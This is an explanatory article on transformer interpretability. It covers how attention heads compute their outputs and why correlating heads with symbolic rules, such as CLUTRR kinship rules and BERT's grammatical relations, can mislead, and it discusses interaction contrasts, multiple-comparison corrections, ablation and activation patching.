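# Attention heads and symbolic rules in transformers: what correlations between them show

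## Attention heads, predicates and rules

The large language models in general use are transformers, a type of neural network. Each transformer contains dozens to thousands of attention heads, small units that move information from one part of the input to another. Some heads seem to follow a pattern that a person could write down. For example, if a head is active whenever a sentence names somebody's father and that father's brother, this suggests that it has something to do with uncles. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, have matched heads in this way to rules of grammar, logic and kinship. But a head often correlates with several similar rules at once, more strongly with some than with others, and a correlation doesn't show that the head carries out any of them.

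### From a sentence to a head's output

Take the unfinished sentence "Ann's father is Bob, Bob's brother is Carl, and Ann's uncle is". A competent language model should continue with "Carl".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently; *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these vectors in sequence. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward network that treats each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The answer's score is the score for "Carl" at the final position.

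A position can read from other positions only through attention heads. In models that write text from left to right, each position reads only from itself and earlier positions. In BERT, an older model trained to fill in hidden words, each position can also read from later ones.

The recipe for a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. For every position the head computes three vectors, multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. The query describes the kind of token to read from, the key describes the token itself, and the value holds what the head would copy from it. To find out how much position *i* reads from position *j*, the head multiplies the query at *i* with the key at *j* entry by entry and adds up the results (a dot product). It then rescales the sum and converts all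 the scores for position *i* into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{s_{in}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vectors with many entries tend to give large dot products, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them in a range where training still works. The formula on the right is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and the weights for one position sum to 1.

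Some invented numbers show the effect. The reading position is the last "is". Suppose that only one token for each name matters, and that the scores are 0 for Ann, 1 for Bob and 3 for Carl. The softmax turns these into weights of about 4%, 11% and 84%. The head then mixes the three values in those proportions and passes the mixture through one more learned matrix, $W_O$:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

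The layer adds this output, and those of its other heads, to the vector already at position *i*. The base version of BERT has 144 heads in total, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head reads is separate from what it copies. Queries and keys determine where it reads, while values and $W_O$ determine what it copies. This matters for matching heads to rules because two heads could both put 84% of their attention weight on Carl, yet one might copy the name while the other copies only the fact that the word is a name.

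Training sets the values in all of these matrices. Pretraining uses a large body of general text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a particular task, such as sorting statements into true and false. It changes the same matrices, so a head may lose the role it had before. Other studies train a small transformer from scratch on an artificial task, where the experimenter knows the rule that generated the data.

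### Predicates, rules and relation patterns

A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of given things. In father(Ann, Bob), which reads "Ann's father is Bob", the predicate is father. Variables such as *x*, *y* and *z* stand for anyone at all, and they allow a general if-then statement:

father(*x*, *y*) ∧ brother(*y*, *z*) ⇒ uncle(*x*, *z*)

The sign ∧ means "and". This rule is a Horn rule, which has any number of conditions joined by "and" and a single conclusion. (Logicians call the conclusion the "head" of the rule, which is unrelated to attention heads.) *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Cheng, Ahmed and Sun, 2023) works with Horn rules whose conditions form a chain, and gives each rule a confidence between 0 and 1. One of its examples reaches the conclusion "uncle" from different conditions: a mother's mother is a grandmother, and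 a grandmother's son is an uncle. So two rules with no condition in common can share a conclusion, and an attention head that is active wherever uncles appear will fit both.

A relation pattern is a regularity that a relation obeys. The standard definitions come from work on knowledge graphs, collections of facts that each link two things by a named relation. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) defines the patterns as follows.

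| Pattern | Form | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | r(*x*, *y*) ⇒ r(*y*, *x*) | If Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann. |
| Inversion | r₂(*x*, *y*) ⇒ r₁(*y*, *x*) | If "animal" is a broader term than "dog", "dog" is a narrower term than "animal". |
| Composition | r₂(*x*, *y*) ∧ r₃(*y*, *z*) ⇒ r₁(*x*, *z*) | My mother's husband is my father. |

The uncle rule is a composition. The definitions have no exceptions, but real families do. For example, a mother's husband may be a stepfather. This is one reason to give rules a confidence value.

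Patterns also overlap heavily in real data. Sun and colleagues cite a count showing that almost 81% of the test facts in FB15k, a widely used test set of general knowledge, can be inferred from just one other fact that directly links the same two things. A right answer on such data is therefore weak evidence about which pattern produced it.

### Four measures of head activity

"Head activity" can mean any number a researcher computes from a head for a given input. Studies mostly use one of four measures, which can give conflicting results for the same head.

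The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the easiest to obtain and draw. It shows which tokens a head attends to but not how much each contributes to the head's output, because a large weight on a small value vector still gives a small result. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found a clear case in pretrained BERT. Heads put remarkably large weights on the separator token that follows each passage in the input, but the vectors those weights multiplied were small. Over 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the rank correlation between weight and vector size was −0.69 for the separator, so the two largely cancelled, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Findings like this are one reason researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain anything.

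The softmax is a plausible cause. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it. In newer models, the weight then often goes to the marker at the start of the text. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing any one of the heads with the most weight on the start marker made almost no difference to accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But removing a quarter of all heads by this criterion made Llama-3.1-8B clearly worse at predicting ordinary text, though it kept most of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

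Other studies use the query-key score before the softmax. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) compare the query of the word "true" or "false" with the key at the end of a statement in instruction-tuned language models. This score doesn't reflect the competition between tokens. Carl's score of 3 gave it 84% of the attention in the example above, but would give it less than 5% if another token in the sentence scored 6. The score also leaves out the values, so it could separate valid from invalid conclusions in a head whose output has no effect. Tulchinskii and colleagues do not claim that the heads they pick are the only ones responsible for the model's logical inferences.

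The size of the output deals with the separator problem, but it ignores direction, and two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore combine weight, size and direction in one number. Token *j*'s share of the head's output at position *i* is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

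where $\tilde v_j$ is the value after multiplication by $W_O$. A negative share means that the token pushes against the overall result. They checked the measure on four pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by deleting the tokens that it ranked highest and seeing how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention weights picked out the important tokens worst, adding size helped, and adding direction helped further.

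The start marker's vectors point against those of other tokens, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that this damps the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) likewise describes first-token values as small but tilted slightly against the rest. Weight on the start marker may therefore not be simply wasted, and a head that looks idle on an exam may still be damping the output.

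The measure closest to behaviour is the head's effect on the answer's score. Because layers add their outputs together, the final score for "Carl" is a sum with a separate term for every head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* how to compute this term, called the direct logit attribution, by multiplying the head's output at the last position by the vector the model uses to score "Carl". Scores have no absolute scale, so researchers commonly take the difference between two candidates, such as "Carl" and "Bob". The results can closely resemble a rule. For example, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that one head in a transformer that places digits in a grid lowers the score of a digit already present in a column and raises the score of an absent one.

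Direct attribution misses any effect a head has through later layers. If one head finds Bob so that a later head can find Bob's brother, the first head may have a direct effect near zero and still be indispensable.

### What it takes to say that a head computes a rule

A match between a rule and any measure of a head's activity supports only the claim that the two rise and fall together. Statistics can rank candidate rules by how well they fit, but even the best fit shows only this covariation. A stronger claim is that the model's answer depends on the head. The strongest is that the head computes the rule, meaning that it derives the conclusion from the conditions.

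A head's activity can covary with a rule, and the model's answer can depend on that head, without the head computing the rule. For example, a head that reads the most recently mentioned man, whoever he is, would read Carl in the example sentence. Its activity would covary with the uncle rule in any data where the uncle comes last, and the answer may well depend on it, since without it nothing carries "Carl" to the end of the sentence. If the middle of the sentence were changed to "Bob's neighbour is Carl", the rule would no longer apply, but the head would still read Carl, because it doesn't use any information about who is whose uncle.

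Several recent papers argue that the field blurs these distinctions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "this head mediates that behaviour" is a causal claim and needs a stated intervention to be precise. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a variable can be present in a model, and even be manipulable, without the model using it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They picked the ten by hand, so this is evidence that papers omit such sections, but not of how often, though a further audit of thirty papers gave a similar result.

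To go beyond covariation, researchers have to change something inside the model. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a head's contribution and record what happens to the answer. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many inputs, which is somewhat less disruptive. If the answer changes, it depended on the head, at least for those inputs.

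If removing a head changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads that become active only when another head fails; in one study, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. More generally, Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that when two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

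Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a source sentence, saves a head's activity, and copies it into a run on a slightly different target sentence. For example, the source might say that Bob's brother is Dan, and the target that he is Carl. If the patched model answers "Dan", that head carried the information that changes the answer. Patching in this direction tests whether a head is sufficient to produce an answer. Copying activity from a wrong run into a correct one tests whether the head is necessary. A head can be necessary but not sufficient if an answer needs two heads together, in which case restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so disrupting only one doesn't change the answer.

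A patch also detects only what differs between the two sentences. Both sentences in the Dan and Carl pair contain the word "brother", so the pair can't show whether a head responds to it. A pair with "brother" in one sentence and "neighbour" in the other could show this.

To test a rule by replacement, a researcher writes the head's supposed rule as a formula or short program and runs the model with that in the head's place. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replace the attention weights of heads in pretrained models with weights that a program computes from the text alone. They leave the values unchanged, so the swap tests the program's account of where a head attends, but not what the head copies. The test also needs a comparison with plain ablation, because any replacement will seem to work if the model doesn't need the head. In TinyLlama,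 one of their models, the programs did no better than setting the same heads to zero until about a quarter of all heads had been replaced.

The standard for the strongest claim is causal abstraction. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises it, a description of a head is correct if intervening on the description has the same effects as intervening on the network. To test the uncle rule this way, a researcher changes the father, the brother and the relation words in turn, and checks each time whether the head's contribution changes as the rule requires. Even if it does, the result covers only the kinds of sentence the researcher tried.

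## Scoring a head against rules that resemble each other

Testing every head in a model against dozens of rules by intervention would take a lot of work. It is easier to score every head against every rule first, then examine only the best matches. The scores form a table with one row per head and one column per rule. When the rules resemble each other, a head can easily score high on the wrong rule, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

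### How to build the table

To fill in the table, a researcher needs a set of texts, a label for the rule each text requires, and one measure of head activity. Each cell holds the correlation, across all the texts, between one head's activity and one rule's label.

Labels are easiest to get when a program writes the texts. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark for family relations. Its program generates a random family tree, picks a relation to ask about, and works backwards through a list of kinship rules to find facts that imply it. Templates and crowd-workers' paraphrases turn these facts into a short story that leaves out the relation.

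Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories Assessing Systematic Generalisation in Neural Models*, show a complete record from the data. In the story, Dorothy goes out for ice cream with her brother Michael, who is the father of Donald. The question is how Dorothy is related to Donald, and the answer is "aunt". The label is "father-sister" because Donald's father is Michael and Michael's sister is Dorothy.

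But this story gives the relation from Dorothy's side, so it contains the word "brother" and never "sister". A head that responds to the word "brother" would be active in a story that counts towards a sister rule. A researcher therefore has to record which words each story contains as well as which rule it is meant to test.

Longer stories have a further problem, because the same answer can be derived in different ways. For example, one can conclude that a daughter's son's sister is a granddaughter by reasoning that a daughter's son is a grandson, and a grandson's sister is a granddaughter. One can also reason that the son's sister is the daughter's own daughter, and a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter. The two derivations use different rules, and the story doesn't determine which label is right. Stories with only two facts avoid this problem.

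### A word detector that scores like a rule detector

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 two-fact stories, 250 for each of four rules: a father's brother is an uncle, a mother's brother is an uncle, a father's sister is an aunt, and a mother's sister is an aunt. Suppose also that the stories use exactly these words and that a head is either active or inactive in each story.

For two yes-or-no quantities, the ordinary correlation coefficient reduces to the phi coefficient:

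$$\phi = \frac{p_{hr} - p_h\,p_r}{\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)\;p_r(1-p_r)}}$$

Here $p_h$ is the share of stories in which the head is active, $p_r$ is the share that call for the rule, and $p_{hr}$ is the share where both hold. Phi is 0 if the head and the rule are unrelated, since $p_{hr}$ then equals $p_h\,p_r$, and 1 if they match perfectly.

Now take a head that is active whenever the word "father" occurs, and only then. It is active in half of the stories, so $p_h = 0.5$. The father's-brother rule applies to a quarter of them, and the head is active in all of those, so $p_r$ and $p_{hr}$ are both 0.25. This gives

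$$\phi = \frac{0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} = \frac{0.125}{0.2165} \approx 0.58$$

The calculation for the father's-sister rule is identical, so the head correlates at 0.58 with both rules. This is a simple case of soft correlation. In a published table, 0.58 would look like a respectable match with two rules about uncles and aunts, although the head detects only a single word.

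A head that is active in only 100 of the 250 father's-brother stories, and in no others, also has a correlation of 0.58 with the father's-brother rule. Its row differs from the previous head's only in the correlations with other rules, such as −0.19 with the father's-sister rule.

Graded activity makes the problem worse. Suppose a head's activity rises by 0.5 when "father" occurs and by another 0.5 when "brother" occurs. The table compares this head with the word detector and with a head that is active only for the father's-brother rule.

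| Invented head | Father's brother | Mother's brother | Father's sister | Mother's sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on "father" | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Half for "father", half for "brother" | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Active only for father's brother | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The middle head only adds up evidence from two separate words, but it correlates strongly with one rule and not at all with the two others that share a word with that rule. A researcher who looked for rows with a single high value would probably mistake it for a rule detector.

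These figures come from balanced data, and few data sets are balanced. Suppose the counts are 450 for father's brother, 50 for mother's brother, 50 for father's sister and 450 for mother's sister. The word "father" still occurs in 500 stories, but the father's-brother rule now applies to 450 of them. The word detector's correlation with this rule rises from 0.58 to 0.90, while its correlation with the father's-sister rule falls to 0.23. The two correlations now differ, although the head has not changed, because "father" usually occurs with "brother" in this data. Adding 100,000 stories in the same proportions would leave the correlation with the father's-brother rule at 0.90.

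### Testing the combination of conditions

A better approach is to ask whether the head responds to the combination of "father" and "brother" beyond its response to each word alone. In the balanced set, each kind of story differs from two others in exactly one word, so the researcher can compare the head's mean activity *m* across all four kinds:

$$I = m_{\text{father's brother}} - m_{\text{mother's brother}} - m_{\text{father's sister}} + m_{\text{mother's sister}}$$

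This is the interaction contrast. For the word detector, the means are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the contrast is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The head that adds up two words has means of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its contrast is also 0, even though its correlation is 0.82. The head that is active only for the father's-brother rule has means of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its contrast is 1. The patchy rule detector, whose correlation is 0.58, has a contrast of 0.4.

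Regression gives the same result in a form that extends to more predicates. The researcher predicts a head's activity from two variables, *F* for "father" and *B* for "brother", each equal to 1 if the word occurs and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{activity} = b_0 + b_1 F + b_2 B + b_3 FB$$

The coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ account for the head's responses to the single words, and $b_3$ equals the interaction contrast. This also holds with the unequal counts, because the regression compares averages, not totals, but the estimate is less precise. If every story is equally noisy, the standard error of the contrast is about 1.7 times as large with counts of 450, 50, 50 and 450 as with 250 of each, because the averages of the two small groups are noisier.

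The interaction contrast is also the error in a prediction. Suppose the researcher leaves out the father's-brother stories and predicts their mean from the other three means, assuming that the effects of the two words simply add up. For the word detector the prediction is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. For the rule detector the prediction is 0 but the true value is 1, so the error is 1. With a longer list of rules, the researcher can hold out several at a time, fit a description of the head to the rest, and check whether it predicts the head's activity on the held-out rules. If "active when the first relation is a parent" predicts that activity well, there is little reason to credit the head with any particular rule about parents.

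It also makes sense to hold out wording. Sinha and colleagues trained several older language models on CLUTRR and tested them on paraphrases they had not seen. The models were far less accurate than a network that read the family graph directly, but they became competitive with it when training and test stories shared the same paraphrases. A good part of what they had learned was therefore tied to particular phrasings, and a head's score on a single set of templates may likewise depend on the templates' wording.

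#### Why an interaction is not proof

The softmax can create an interaction that is absent from the query-key scores. Suppose that "father" and "brother" each add 2 to a head's score for the token it reads. The scores for stories with both words, only "father", only "brother" and neither are then 4, 2, 2 and 0, with a contrast of 0. Now suppose that one other token competes for the head's attention. Each word still adds 2 to the first token's score, but the contrast in attention weights depends on the competitor's score. If that score is 4, the weights on the first token are about 0.50, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.02, and their contrast is 0.28. If it is 2, the contrast is 0, and if it is 0, the contrast is −0.28.

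A researcher can avoid this particular problem by computing the contrast on the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights. This equals the difference between their scores, so the softmax adds nothing to the contrast. But the scores depend on earlier layers, whose feed-forward networks contain units that behave much like thresholds. If such a unit receives 1 for "father" and 1 for "brother" and becomes active only when the total exceeds 1.5, a head that reads its output will have an interaction contrast of 1.

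The threshold unit detects when "father" and "brother" both occur, but the uncle rule also requires the two facts to be about the same person. In "Ann's father is Bob, and Dave's brother is Carl", both words occur, so the unit would be active even though nobody has been shown to be an uncle. A test set therefore needs stories like this one, which contain the right words but don't connect the two facts through a shared person. A head that also passes this test is a good candidate for the interventions that could show what it does.

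A head with a contrast near 0 may still be useful to the model, since heads in real models often serve several relations at once.

### How far real kinship rules overlap

CLUTRR's own rules overlap at least as much as the four rules in the invented example, which have two words each. Sinha and colleagues list 16 rules, which generate stories about 22 relations, such as "son" and "sister-in-law". The list ignores gender, so a single rule, that a parent's sibling is an uncle or aunt, covers all four rules in the example.

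Each rule has two conditions. "Child" is a condition in 8 of the 16 rules, "sibling" in 7, "parent" in 5 and "spouse" in 4. Of the 120 pairs of rules, 64 share at least one condition. A head that detects only "child" could therefore correlate with 8 rules, to a degree that depends on how often each rule occurs.

In three pairs, the two rules have the same conditions in the opposite order. For example, a parent's sibling is an uncle or aunt, but a sibling's parent is one's own parent. A child's spouse is a son- or daughter-in-law, while CLUTRR counts a spouse's child as one's own. A head that detects both conditions but not their order will match both rules in a pair.

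For the uncle-or-aunt rule, CLUTRR happens to contain a complete set of four for the interaction contrast:

| First relation | Second relation: sibling | Second relation: parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Uncle or aunt | Grandparent |
| Sibling | Sibling | Parent |

Twelve of the 16 rules belong to at least one set of this kind. "Spouse" is the second condition in only one rule, the one about a child's spouse. With CLUTRR's two-fact stories alone, no statistical method can distinguish a head that detects this rule from one that detects a spouse in second place. A researcher would have to write extra stories, for example about a brother's wife, or treat the two descriptions as one, much as some methods merge predicates that always fire together.

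Gender is another confound. The last person's gender decides between "uncle" and "aunt", so in the invented example every story with "brother" has the answer "uncle". A head that detects "brother" and a head that raises the score of "uncle" would have the same row in the table. Models may well rely on such cues. Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of a recurrent network with attention rose from 58% to 76% when the test stories included extra facts that it didn't need. They suggest that these facts revealed people's genders.

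The labels are also less certain than the list implies. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,361 CLUTRR test questions and found that about 47% involve one of four compositions for which a step-family or in-law relation could also be correct. A spouse's child may be a stepchild, and a child's grandmother may be one's mother-in-law. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) also notes that a grandmother's daughter can be a mother or an aunt. If a head tracked real kinship, including these exceptions, scoring it against the official labels would count some of its correct behaviour as error and lower its correlation.

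### Chance matches in a large table

The number of columns depends on which list of rules the researcher uses. If the rules distinguish gender, a father's mother and a mother's mother need separate rules, and the list grows well beyond 16. Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote 92 composition rules for CLUTRR by hand in *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023). Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 produce rules from 2,000 training examples. They kept the 98 rules that came up at least twice and for which GPT-4 correctly answered at least 70% of the examples containing the rule.

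BERT's base version has 144 heads, so with 98 rules the table has 14,112 cells, each a separate statistical test. At the 1% significance level, about 141 of these tests would show a correlation by chance even if no head were related to any rule. With the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, there would be about 1,000 false positives. Because the rules overlap, false positives will tend to cluster among similar rules, which can look like a meaningful pattern.

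The problem grows with chain length because longer chains have more possible rules. *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of CLUTRR with 20 distinct chains of three relations and 2,814 of seven. Distinguishing gender doubles both numbers. Testing 144 heads against all 5,628 gendered chains of seven would take about 810,000 tests and produce about 8,100 hits by chance.

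The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14,112 tests and an overall level of 1%, each cell must reach a level of about 0.0000007. With 1,000 stories, this raises the smallest significant correlation from about 0.08 to about 0.16. These figures are approximate and least reliable for rules that apply to only a few stories.

A permutation test avoids the approximation. The researcher shuffles the rule labels among the stories, leaves the head activity unchanged, recomputes the whole table and records its largest correlation. After several thousand shuffles, these maxima show how large a correlation chance can produce somewhere in the table. A real correlation larger than 99% of them is unlikely to be an accident. The test also accounts for overlap between rules, because each story's labels are moved as a set and its head activities stay together.

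Neither correction addresses lookalike rules. The word detector's correlation of 0.58 is far above 0.16, and more shuffles wouldn't change that, because the head does respond to something in the stories. Shuffling all the labels tests only whether the head has any relation to them. To test whether the head responds to the combination of the two words, the researcher can first fit the regression without its last term, leaving only the separate effects of "father" and "brother". The researcher then shuffles what this regression leaves unexplained, adds it back to the predictions, and recomputes the interaction contrast. Repeating this many times shows how large a contrast can arise when the two words' effects only add up.

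Untrained models provide a different check. In a transformer with random weights, "father" and "mother" still have different vectors, so some heads will behave differently in the two kinds of story and correlate with rules about fathers. If the best heads of a trained model score no higher than the best heads of several untrained copies, the correlations reflect the wording of the stories, not anything the model has learned. For a fine-tuned model, the pretrained version is a second baseline, because fine-tuning can't have produced a correlation that was already there.

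### What researchers have done with models tuned on CLUTRR

A search found no studies that correlate individual heads with CLUTRR's rules. The closest is *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which studies pretrained models from several families, as well as GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on CLUTRR stories. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence about how one person is related to another, and the next word is the answer.

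Curth and colleagues changed one relation word at a time, always to another of the same gender, such as "brother" to "father". This removes one of the confounds described above. They then used activation patching to restore the original vector at a single position and layer, and measured how much this restored the original answer. They used up to 30 stories per setting, all chosen because the word change had altered the model's answer.

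In the pretrained models, information generally moved between positions at earlier layers when the chain of relations was longer. Chain length had a clearer effect on the fine-tuned models, especially those trained without trying to preserve general language ability. Those models used more layers for longer chains and reached plausible answers earlier for short ones. These results are causal evidence about where the network combines the facts. But the vector that Curth and colleagues restored combines the outputs of every head and feed-forward network in the earlier layers, so the results don't identify a particular head or rule.

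*LoFiT* adapts a model by training small offset vectors for selected heads. Its application to Llama 2-7B on CLUTRR also provides tentative evidence at the level of heads.

 

*LoFiT* (2024) lists the ten vocabulary items closest to each of several learned offsets. One head's list includes "cousin", "father", "uncle", "brothers" and "sister". Another head's list is mostly words for parents and ancestors, in more than one language. So training seems to have pushed the first head towards family relations in general and the second towards a narrower group. But because the lists describe what training added to each head and not when the head is active, they can't show whether either head follows a rule.

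## BERT heads and relations between words, before and after fine-tuning

Grammatical relations are convenient to match to attention heads because linguists have already labelled large collections of sentences by hand. Several studies did this for BERT in 2019 and 2020. They also developed the main baselines and controls for such matches, and some disabled the matching heads to test whether the model depended on them.

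### Scoring heads on grammatical relations

In dependency grammar, every word in a sentence except one depends on another word, and each link has a label. In "She ate the apple", "apple" depends on "ate" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "apple" as its determiner. Linguists call "ate" the "head" of "apple", but the term "governing word" avoids confusion with attention heads.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used each of the 144 heads in pretrained BERT-base, without further training, to predict grammatical relations between words. For each word in a set of newspaper sentences, the prediction was the other word that received the most attention from the head, ignoring BERT's special markers. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the word's governing word. They also scored the opposite direction, from the governing word to its dependent.

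Many grammatical relations link neighbouring words, so a head that always attends to the next word will get some of them right. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-position rule for the relation being tested, such as "the governing word is always the next one".

No head did well on grammar as a whole. The best one found 34.5% of all grammatical links between words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Some heads did far better on single relations. One head found the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked later mentions of a person or thing to an earlier mention with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

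Their results also contain a soft correlation. The same head in layer 4 scored highest on four relations: nouns that modify nouns, adjectives, auxiliary verbs and passive auxiliaries. For all four, the best fixed-position rule is to pick the next word. The head beat that rule by only 0.2 to 10 points on the first three relations, so a general tendency to attend to the next word would explain most of its score. On passive auxiliaries it scored 82.5% against the rule's 40.5%, so it must do something more. The measure can't show what, because accuracy for a relation covers only the words that have that relation, and a head isn't penalized for linking all other words in the same way.

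Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all heads together, along with word vectors. It found the governing word 77% of the time, but only 30% when most of BERT's weights were random. They didn't run this comparison for single heads.

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) scored the 384 heads of BERT-large on a different set of sentences from the one Clark and colleagues used, and counted a link in either direction as correct. The table compares their results for the version of BERT-large that ignores capital letters with Clark and colleagues' results for BERT-base. All figures are percentages.

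| Relation | BERT-base, best head | BERT-base, fixed position | BERT-large, best head | BERT-large, fixed position | Untrained BERT-large, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

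The untrained network never exceeded about 22% on any relation, so luck in picking the best head explains little of the trained network's scores. Word order explains much more, especially for adjectives and adverbs, where the best trained head was only about 5 points better than a fixed position. For direct objects, the gap was 46 points. Htut and colleagues also built a complete grammatical tree for each sentence from a single head's weights, but these trees were not much better than chaining each word to its neighbour.

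### Two heads that match semantic roles

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for heads that match relations of meaning between words. They used FrameNet, a database of types of situation, called frames, and the roles in each. A commercial transaction, for example, has a buyer, a seller and goods. In "He was becoming agitated", "agitated" evokes a frame about emotion and "he" fills a role in it. Kovaleva and colleagues call a word that evokes a frame a predicate, in the grammatical rather than the logical sense.

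FrameNet marks only one frame per sentence, so a long sentence may contain other, unlabelled role links. The researchers therefore kept only sentences of up to 12 tokens, with role-fillers of up to three tokens. They also dropped sentences where the linked words were less than two tokens apart, to exclude heads that simply attend to the neighbouring token. This left 473 sentences. For each head in pretrained BERT-base, they took the largest attention weight between the two ends of the labelled link and averaged it over the sentences.

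Two heads had the highest averages, 0.201 and 0.209. Both are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because any list of 144 different values has one or two above its 99th percentile. Kovaleva and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network or the best fixed position for this test, and they call the result limited evidence.

They then fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. In the fine-tuned models, they disabled heads by setting all their attention weights equal. A disabled head still passes on information but no longer selects where it comes from.

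Disabling either of the two FrameNet heads didn't lower accuracy on any task. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on information about who fills which role. That may be right, but they disabled the heads one at a time, so the remaining head may have made up for the disabled one. The tasks may also be solvable without this information.

Every task had some heads whose removal improved the model. The gains from disabling one head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2 on a paraphrase task. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another. RTE is the smallest of the seven data sets, so a handful of examples can produce a gain of that size.

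The models for RTE and sentence similarity did both depend on the same two heads, but in a random set of inputs these heads simply put high weight on words that occur in both sentences. Comparing the sentences word by word is probably enough for a model to do fairly well on both tasks.

### Whether fine-tuning strengthens a match

Kovaleva and colleagues compared BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks and found that the last two layers changed most for six of them. A few heads also shifted towards nouns, verbs or negation words, as the researchers had expected when a task called for it, but the weights on these words were negligible compared with those on BERT's special tokens.

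Htut and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and, separately, whether one sentence follows from another. Neither task much changed how well the model's attention heads matched grammatical relations. After training on the second task, the best accuracy for direct objects fell from 86.4% to 83.0%, while the best accuracy for clauses that serve as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. Such clauses are rare, however, and every accuracy reported for them is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that there were only 27 examples and that the gain amounts to four of them.

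Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers the match between heads and grammar may depend on the task. Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, scored heads on how well they matched the grouping of words into phrases. Fine-tuning on sentence similarity lowered the average match in the upper layers, and fine-tuning on natural language inference raised it.

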